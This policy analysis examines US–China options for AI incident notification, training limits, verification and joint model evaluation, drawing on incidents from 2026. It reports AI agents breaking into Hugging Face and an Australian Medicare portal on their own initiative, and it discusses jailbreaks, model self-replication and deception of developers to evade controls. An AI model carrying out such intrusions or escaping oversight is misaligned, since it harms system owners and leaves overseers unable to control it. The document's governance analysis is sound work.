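A government can notify others only of AI incidents it knows about, so notification depends on domestic reporting laws. The main ones are in the European Union and a few American states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which include incident reporting. Illinois's law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

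| Rule | Deadline for a first report | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "without undue delay" under the Act. Under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office | The duty has applied since August 2025 and the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026. The code is voluntary |
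| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU duty applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Signatories to the code also commit to sending follow-up reports at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. Companies that don't sign the code, such as Meta, still have to meet the Act's vaguer standard.

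The two American laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and on 17 November its attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The New York and California laws set short deadlines but have narrow triggers. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out the New York definitions. A "catastrophic risk" involves death or serious injury to more than fifty people or over $1 billion in property damage. A loss of control or theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. California's definitions are nearly the same, with one useful addition. A developer must also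 report a model that deceives the developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the laws mostly require a report after people have been hurt, whereas the nuclear agreements require one when people might be hurt.

The reports also have no required route to whichever federal office will run the channel with China. California's law allows the state to forward reports to the federal government but doesn't require it to. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports with one another through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would help if the federal government were also on it. Congress has not passed a law equivalent to the states' laws.

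China's side of the chain is harder to see from outside. Since November 2025, its internet regulator has required network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents within hours, faster than any of the laws above require. Those rules cover attacks and failures on an operator's own network, so they may be a poor fit for an AI agent that broke into someone else's network and left its developer's unharmed.

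### The break-in at Hugging Face

If the channel had existed in July 2026, governments probably would not have used it during OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI believed its agents were working alone, so it had nothing to report when a report would have mattered most. California's law was in force but did not cover the break-in, which injured nobody, as Pho (2026) explains in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

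New York's law would probably not have applied either, because its triggers are so similar. The EU's code would come closer, since it calls for serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out prototypes that haven't reached the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so it could have argued that it didn't have to report the incident.

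If it had told Washington anyway, officials would have had to decide whether one American company's attack on another company's servers was a national security event for China. The attack was not one under the 1971 wording, because nobody could have mistaken it for the start of a war, but it probably was under the 1986 wording, since agents with internet access can reach a server in any country.

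The first alert would also have badly understated the number of agents, which became public only in late August. China might have taken the corrected figure as proof that the first alert was a lie. A rule that every alert is provisional, and that updates will follow at fixed intervals, would make corrections look normal.

### The Medicare statistics portal

A quieter incident had already happened in June, when an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that publishes figures about Australia's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails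 and texts that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard nothing until nine days after the email.

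The whole process took about 92 days. Detection took up to 54 days, OpenAI then took about 29 to tell anyone, and delays within the Australian government added nine. A round-the-clock contact point like the one the 1986 convention requires could have cut those nine days to hours, but it would not have shortened the other 83.

Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the delay "utterly unacceptable" but said the impact was relatively minor. The files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The harm would fall below any sensible threshold for urgently alerting a head of government, but the agent's behavior was a serious warning. A system with an ordinary research task had attacked a government computer on its own initiative, three weeks before the test that led to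 the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had known about the incident in June and had to report it, the company would have had a reason to run the July test differently.

The US–Chinese channel would not have helped Australia when an American company's agent entered an Australian system, because Australia was not a party to it. The 1986 convention avoids this problem by requiring notification of any state that may be affected. Under a similar rule for AI, the American government would have had to warn Australia, whereas in practice a company sent an email to a public inbox.

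OpenAI has since become faster at notifying governments once it discovers an incident. On 29 September it discovered that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website and old bushfire data in June, and it told the state and Australia's signals intelligence agency after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026). Notification had previously taken about a month after discovery. Detection still took more than three months, and this was the sixth Australian government site that OpenAI had to notify.

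The Medicare case would be more worrying if the victim were China. If an American agent broke into a ministry's portal in Beijing, Chinese security staff might trace the intrusion to American servers within days. When asked, the American government would truthfully say it knew nothing, and the developer might need two months to discover that its agent was responsible.

A bilateral channel could still lead to something wider. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told ABC News that the mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow. After its 1971 agreement with the United States on nuclear accidents, the Soviet Union made similar agreements with France in 1976 and Britain in 1977. The Trump administration would probably accept further bilateral channels more readily than a convention. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the administration's science adviser, wrote after the September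 summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Objections to an incident channel

Sceptics point first to China's record of not answering calls in a crisis. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for hours. In August 2022 Beijing suspended several military dialogues over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. If China behaved the same way again, the AI channel would fail in the kind of crisis it exists for.

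One decent reply is that an incident alert differs from those calls. The Americans wanted a conversation, and China refused it partly to show displeasure. An alert gives the recipient information that it wants, and a written one is useful even if nobody answers. The two militaries are also talking again. Their annual working group on crisis communications met on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese defence ministry's account, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), also stresses avoiding miscalculation. But a meeting in a calm month is weak evidence of how a channel would work in a crisis, and regular practice would be better evidence. Operators on the Washington–Moscow line have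 long exchanged test messages every hour. An AI channel could do the same and require each side to acknowledge every message within, say, one hour, so that a missed acknowledgement would reveal a problem before a crisis.

The objection about secrecy is stronger. A government that reports that a model escaped its controls and broke into a bank also reveals that it has a model capable of doing so. The report may also reveal a software flaw that a rival could use elsewhere. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have argued that AI safety talks serve the United States because they offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose little.

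A careful format would keep much of the sensitive information out of a notification. The recipient mainly needs to know when the incident began, which systems it affected, whether it is continuing, and that nobody ordered it. None of this requires describing the model or its training, just as the 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents requires details of a release but not the reactor's design. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. If the incident involves a flaw that others could exploit, the sender can warn the affected system's owner first and everyone else after the repair. Even a bare alert would still reveal that a laboratory's controls failed, and a government that cares most about its lead may be unwilling to admit this.

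Governments could also abuse the channel. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could blame a runaway AI agent, and the excuse will sound more plausible as such accidents become better known. Suppose, for illustration, that the victim initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and that a government would send an "it was an accident" message after 90% of real accidents and 50% of deliberate attacks. The message should then raise the victim's estimate of the chance of an accident only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%.

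A message sent before the victim has noticed anything is much stronger evidence of an accident, because an attacker has little reason to send one. If such early warnings followed 60% of accidents and 5% of attacks, receiving one would raise the chance that the incident was an accident from 50% to about 92%. Records that the victim's own experts can check against their logs would also help, since an attacker would find them hard to fake. A government that sent false alerts to make its rival panic or pause would also lose the use of the channel for its real accidents.

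The absence of an alert is harder to interpret. With the same illustrative numbers, a government that expected an alert and got none would put the chance of an accident at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. That inference is sound only if the other side would have known about the accident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, so silence in the first weeks of an incident may mean only that the developer hasn't looked yet. Officials who trust the channel without knowing this could become more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

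## Limits on specific kinds of AI training and deployment

A limit on AI training or deployment could prevent an accident by forbidding the activity that might cause it, whereas an incident alert helps only after something has gone wrong. Governments would also give up more by accepting a limit. In 1963, negotiators who could not agree on inspections banned the nuclear tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory and exempted the rest. Two governments that distrust each other would probably treat AI the same way, so the limits they choose would depend on how much of each other's AI work they can see.

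### What a rival can see from outside

| Activity | What a rival can see without inspectors | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | The whole model, which anyone can download and test | How the developer trained it |
| Selling access to a model online | The model's answers to any question a customer asks | The weights, and any version without safeguards |
| Building a large data centre | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines in satellite images | What the chips inside are doing |
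| A very large training run | A site big enough to hold it | Whether the run is happening |
| Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a small set of examples) | Almost nothing | Almost everything |
| Research on better algorithms | Whatever the researchers publish | The rest |
| Using a model inside the company | Nothing, unless the model attacks somebody outside | Everything else |

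Of the AI activities an agreement might restrict, only public release is as visible as a nuclear test in the atmosphere. Radioactive debris showed that a bomb had gone off, but the existence of a large data centre shows only that its owner could train a large model there. The same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and satellite images look the same in both cases. So even though large data centres are visible, a ban on large training runs would need some way to check what the chips inside are doing.

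Much of the alarm in 2026 came from unreleased AI models. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased prototype, and the code-breaking discoveries that worried American officials this autumn came from tests of unreleased models. A treaty that covered only public releases would not have prevented either.

### Proposed red lines

*Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of leading Chinese and Western AI scientists, lists five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations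 backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, the United States and China have not announced any limit of this kind.

Unlike the test ban, which prohibited actions by governments, these red lines describe what an AI system must never do. Someone has to turn each one into a rule that a laboratory can follow and an outsider can check, which is much harder for some red lines than for others.

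Governments would give up little by accepting a ban on autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and runs there without permission. No government gains when its own models escape. But the IDAIS wording covers any system that is able to copy itself, and a capable agent with access to its own weights already has most of the skills it needs, such as renting a server and moving files. Controlling the agent's access to its weights is easier than limiting its skills. If a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, and the laboratory caps traffic leaving the computers that hold them at one megabyte a second, a full copy would take more than eleven days to get out. Laboratories also have their own reasons to want such a cap, since it slows thieves. A rival government would still need an inspector on site to confirm that the cap exists.

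Forbidding AI systems from doing AI research without human oversight would be a far greater sacrifice, because AI already writes much of the code at leading laboratories, and they compete on how fast they can improve their models. The danger from such research is also larger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that do AI research produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. MIRI wants to stop progress before any system could start that loop.

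An oversight rule is hard to apply because "oversight" can describe very different amounts of review. If a laboratory runs a thousand research agents that each propose ten experiments a day, and a person needs five minutes to judge each proposal, the laboratory needs about a hundred full-time reviewers. A competitor whose manager approves a one-page summary every evening could also say that a human oversees its research. Nobody outside either company would know the difference, and the companies might not know much more, as OpenAI found in July.

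A rule against AI models helping with biological weapons looks more promising, because the American and Chinese governments both fear these weapons and a pathogen can cross any border. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans the weapons, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Outsiders could do some of the checking for public AI models. Scientists in each country could put dangerous questions to the other country's models and complain if a model answered.

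Governments that ban models from helping with biological weapons would need to agree on how harmful an answer must be to count as a breach. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that developers probably can't make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, so a literal ban would put every developer in breach. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many different tasks it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. They designed it for hacking, but a treaty on biological weapons would need something similar. The treaty would also need to cover models whose weights are public, because anyone with modest computing power can fine-tune such a model until it stops refusing.

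A limit on publishing the weights of models above some level of danger therefore naturally complements a biological rule. Of the candidates, it also best fits the logic of the test ban, since any violation would be public. Prevention matters more than punishment here because a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He thinks export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

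The obstacles are mostly political and legal. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so a limit on publishing them would hurt China more than the United States, and Beijing would want something in return. The American government might also struggle to enforce its side of the agreement. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The two governments would also need tests that both accept to measure a model's danger before it is published.

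### Training above a compute threshold

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. The European Union, California and New York use thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations to decide which developers must report incidents. MIRI's draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI models.

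A ban at 10^24 operations would be severe enough to stop any company from legally training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. That Chinese model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train by MIRI's own figures. MIRI sets the limit this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and, given the size of the loss it expects, it thinks guessing too high would be far worse than guessing too low. Its *Summary* (2026) states that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

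Computation has an advantage over the red lines as a basis for a treaty, because a developer can estimate how much a training run will use before it begins but learns what the model can do only afterwards. Computation also needs chips and electricity, which leave traces, though these shrink quickly as the threshold falls. The rough figures below assume a chip like Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 useful operations a second in practice and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

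| Size of the training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | about 11,600 | 16 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | about 1,160 | 1.6 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations | about 116 | 160 kilowatts |
| 10^22 operations | 1 or 2 | about 2 kilowatts |

A training run of 10^26 operations needs a substantial industrial site, while a run of 10^24 would fit in one large room and use about as much power as an office building. MIRI argues that verification is practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. That is true at 10^26, but MIRI's proposed ban starts at 10^24. Lower thresholds would remove more danger but are harder to police.

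The draft also bans anyone from gathering more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the same assumptions, a hidden cluster of that size would need about two years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, which is a real obstacle. But it could complete a run of 10^22 operations in a week, so a cheater could still do a lot of training in the range that MIRI wants to monitor.

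MIRI doesn't expect governments to accept the whole package at once, and its draft includes a staged version that starts from present conditions. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* expects separate treaties to cover separate parts of the problem. A near-miss could lead to one of those treaties and none of the others.

### Checking that the other side complies

Verifying a training limit starts at the chip factories. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates factory inspection as highly feasible, with a lead time of under a year. Inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that a factory had the capacity it claimed and was not making or shipping chips without permission. The same paper considers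 a secret chip supply chain very difficult to build, and suggests that international rules backed by whistleblower programmes might be enough to expose one.

The chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. MIRI proposes that intelligence agencies and police look for them using sales records, compulsory declarations, power consumption data and short-notice inspections. The count would have to be very accurate. If a country had a million H100s and the count missed 1% of them, those 10,000 chips could together complete a run of 10^24 operations in little more than a day. They would draw about 14 megawatts, which might make them detectable. Chips scattered in groups of sixteen would be very hard to detect, but they would be nearly useless unless the owner could link the groups over the internet. Researchers are getting better at training models across distant sites, which weakens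 the 16-chip rule.

Inspectors can't tell from the chips' location alone whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. To let them check, MIRI would at first give them continuous physical access to the chips. This raises the transparency–security trade-off again, and MIRI lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its plan.

If each chip logged what kind of work it had done, in a form its owner couldn't alter, inspectors could read the log instead of examining the work. MIRI hopes that such mechanisms would mean fewer inspections and more freedom to use chips for safe purposes, but its draft has the member states develop them after the agreement begins. A chip designer could also hide a way round the mechanism. *Mechanisms to Verify* proposes that international inspectors evaluate the designs and test a few finished chips at random, and warns that they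 may need many such tests throughout the design process. Random testing works well when only some of the chips have been tampered with. If 1% were faulty, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time, though testing wouldn't help if the inspectors couldn't recognise the flaw.

Whistleblowing is the main check on work that needs few chips, such as research on algorithms, and it is more effective against large projects. If each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of exposure is 63% with 100 staff and 18% with 20. Laboratories that hand research to AI agents need fewer people, so whistleblowing will probably become less effective just as the research becomes more dangerous.

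An informant also has to know that the work is forbidden. Scher (2025), one of MIRI's drafters, acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that benign AI work is hard to separate from the dangerous kind. For example, a technique that makes training cheaper helps a hospital and a weapons laboratory equally.

A scare may fade before the monitoring equipment is ready. Officials could start watching for public releases immediately and could perhaps have inspectors in chip factories within a year, but they could not get trustworthy on-chip records until engineers had built record-keeping into new chips and those chips had replaced the old ones.

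### Displacement

A training limit that everyone obeys can still fail through displacement, when the restricted activity shifts to a form the limit does not cover. For example, nuclear testing moved underground after the 1963 test ban treaty, which did not prohibit underground tests. A compute threshold could lead to a similar shift, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation.

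Suppose that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and that two governments ban training runs above 10^25 operations. After t years, a model that once needed 10^25 operations needs only

10^25 / 3^t

This falls to 10^24 when 3^t = 10, after about 2.1 years. A laboratory could then use a run a tenth of the legal size to build the model that the governments had meant to prevent. On the table's assumptions, the project would need 116 chips instead of 1,160. Just before the end of the fourth year it would need 16, which MIRI's draft would let anyone own without telling an inspector.

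The threefold rate is an assumption; MIRI says only that capability at a fixed scale of training rises rapidly. By the same measure, the limit would last 3.3 years if the rate were twofold and one year if AI researchers pushed it to tenfold.

A limit on training computation can delay AI progress even if more efficient methods weaken it over time. Suppose that without the limit, laboratories would quadruple the computation they spend on their largest run each year. Combined with the threefold annual gain in efficiency, their effective training computation would grow twelvefold a year and reach a hundred times the limit in about 1.9 years. Under the limit, only the efficiency gain continues, and the same progress takes 4.2 years. Governments would gain a little over two years, or more if researchers need very large runs to discover the better methods. Whether the delay justifies the limit's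 drawbacks depends on what governments do with the extra time.

Governments could try to keep pace with efficiency gains by lowering the threshold, and MIRI's draft lets them change it after the agreement takes effect. Cutting it to a third of its level every year would cancel the assumed gain. But each year the limit would also cover more ordinary business and university research, including runs further down the table that nobody can see. The other remedy is to slow the gains themselves, so MIRI's draft also restricts research into algorithms. Such research is among the least visible activities, so enforcement that began with large data centres would end up depending on interviews and informants.

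Laboratories could get round the limit without any new discovery by using more computation to run a model. A model given a day to work on a problem may match a larger one that answers in a minute. Laboratories could also improve an existing model through many rounds of fine-tuning, each below the threshold. A careful treaty would count all the computation used to develop a model and its ancestors, but inspectors would then need honest records going back years.

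Development can also move between countries. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the two countries paused together without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The second estimate is encouraging for a deal between the two powers, since getting one more country to agree would make the limit last much longer.

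### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The two governments agreed on no limits, but the American government imposed some at home. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order under export control law on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. ABC News reported the shutdown within hours in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

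The order gave no details of the concern. Anthropic later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order removed almost none of the danger, because the people it shut out could get the same help from other models, including a Chinese one.

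The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

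The episode shows how quickly a limit on deployment can take effect when the weights sit on servers that a company controls. If Anthropic had published the weights, no order could have recalled them. The episode also shows the problem with not defining the forbidden level of danger beforehand. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and tied to technical facts. It argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if applied across the industry. Foreign governments would raise the same objection to a treaty with a vague trigger, and would also suspect the other side of using it to hold back their companies.

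Washington has since made its limits more regular, but it hasn't published them, so foreign governments can't match them. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary" framework for frontier models in early August and declined to release it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several models.

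### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December the press reported that the administration had asked AI companies to pause research on the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that their models were progressing much faster than expected in this area. The companies had not broken encryption, VandeHei writes, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

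Accounts differ on how far the companies complied. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had paused. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed people who said that all three had paused and that Google's research had been stopped since November. One of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop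 new attacks. The companies did not say whether they had paused their research, and they agreed with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Goldwasser applies the displacement argument to countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave more weight to the other side, saying on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees the results. Reuters reports that the NSA is now considering going further, by requiring security clearances for some cryptography work in the AI industry and a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish how the agency would enforce a clearance rule, or whether the proposals would become formal requirements.

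This limit covers internal research, which a rival can hardly see, and it was possible only because the companies volunteered their findings to a government with great power over them. The United States and China do not volunteer such findings to each other, and neither has that kind of power over the other. If Washington offered to stop AI code-breaking research in return for the same promise from China, neither government could check the other's laboratories without access that both would refuse. The proposed first look would make the American promise even harder to believe, since Beijing could reasonably suspect that the research had moved to the NSA.

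## Shared evaluation of advanced models

Governments that refuse to halt a line of AI research may still agree to test the models it produces. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves, usually before release. Testers might check whether a model can break into a bank's network, or whether it hides its own mistakes. If rival governments shared some of this work, each would have less reason to fear a careless release by the other. But a good test also reveals a model's capabilities, which are what a rival most wants to know.

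### Four degrees of sharing

| Kind of sharing | What a government hands over | What a rival could learn | Where it happens now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | Descriptions of how it tests models | Which dangers worry it, and how skilled its testers are | The United States and China expect to do this |
| Common standards | A promise to test in an agreed way | Little more, except where it wants the pass mark | Ten friendly members have begun |
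| Joint tests | Staff, test questions and working tools | Secret questions, and tricks for getting a model to do its best | The same ten, on a small scale |
| Access to models | A working model, sometimes without safeguards | What the model can do and where it fails | American companies give it to their own government and sometimes to Britain's |

In the speech the Treasury released on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as ChinaTechNews quoted him. This means each side tells the other how it tests. The terms don't require either side to change its tests, share results or give the other's experts access to a model, and they set no date. Bessent left room for more, saying the need to engage in "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced.

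The obstacle to common standards is deciding who writes them, not secrecy, since they would reveal hardly more than an exchange of methods. Bessent said in May that Washington wants its own practices to become the world's, and Beijing is unlikely to agree. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that states also use standards bodies to help their own companies, although it describes Chinese misuse of the process as the exception.

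Secrecy explains the lack of joint tests and access to models. In June the American government barred all foreigners from using two Anthropic models, so it would be unlikely to give a Chinese institute access to the next one. A tester with extensive access could also use distillation, which means recording thousands of the model's answers and training a cheaper imitation on them.

### The network of government institutes

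Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

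The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, the testers used a model whose weights Meta had already published, so no company had to share secrets with a foreign government. They ran the model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The network learned mainly about procedure. Because the members had documented each step, they could discuss how differences in method had affected the results.

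Two institutes can get different scores for the same model if one demands a one-letter answer to each question and the other lets the model reason first. Friendly governments can resolve the difference by comparing their test methods, but two rivals who saw only the scores might each conclude that the other was lying.

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, published that July, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists nine participants, not including the United States. The Australian list for the language exercise also omits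 it. The American institute remains a member of the network, but NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, promised in February to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

The members set out a preliminary consensus that month in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and completed their first agreed guidance in July. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It recommends that testers define what they are measuring before they start, check the automatic grader against human judgment on a sample, and record every change they make to a prompt. It also recommends that they grade all models' answers in the same way, though they may need to prompt each model differently, because a test with a poorly suited prompt is weak evidence of what a model can do.

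The guidance does not cover the tests that matter most after the incidents of 2026, including tests of safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model makes its user more dangerous. It also leaves out agents, although its drafters think much of the advice applies to them, and refers readers elsewhere for how to configure a sandbox, the sealed computer environment in which testers run an agent. Ten governments on good terms thus took twenty months to agree on the simplest kind of test. The network plans to cover agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

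China can already read all of this, because the members publish it. An exchange with Beijing would therefore add something only if it covered what the network withholds, or China's own methods, which outsiders know less well. Canada's institute sensibly proposes that evaluators disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold data on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers and any details that would help people bypass a model's safeguards.

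### The American framework for access before release

The US government gets far more access to advanced models from its own companies than it offers anyone else. The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. In practice the framework is less voluntary than it sounds, as Conner argued in October. By then the government had forced the withdrawal of the two Anthropic models, and OpenAI had at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies that saw this happen will probably not treat the framework as optional.

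In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Hiding the test questions is reasonable, since developers could train their models to pass. The case for hiding the list of dangers or the consequence of failing is weaker. Before exchanging best practices with Beijing, an official would have to decide whether to share things that the administration has not told Congress or the public.

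The 30-day window also excludes research prototypes that nobody intends to release, because it counts back from a release date. A prototype of that kind was mainly responsible for the July break-in, which also began in an evaluation.

### Sharing safety without sharing capability

The two nuclear superpowers faced a version of this problem. In the early 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States then shared the basic design with the Soviet Union. A lock on a Soviet warhead also protected Americans, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

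In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) found that such transfers depend heavily on the complexity of the device. An engineer can describe a simple lock in a speech, but a sophisticated one, built deep into the warhead, takes practical know-how that people pass on by working together for months, and the visitors learn a lot about the warhead in the process. This helps to explain why the United States, which had told its main enemy about the early locks, reportedly turned down a Chinese request for help with locks in the 1990s.

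Bucknall and colleagues, more than twenty researchers from universities and policy institutes, apply a similar test to AI. They identify four risks for a government that works with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could make the most capable AI everywhere more capable still.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weaknesses in the power grid.
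- It could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

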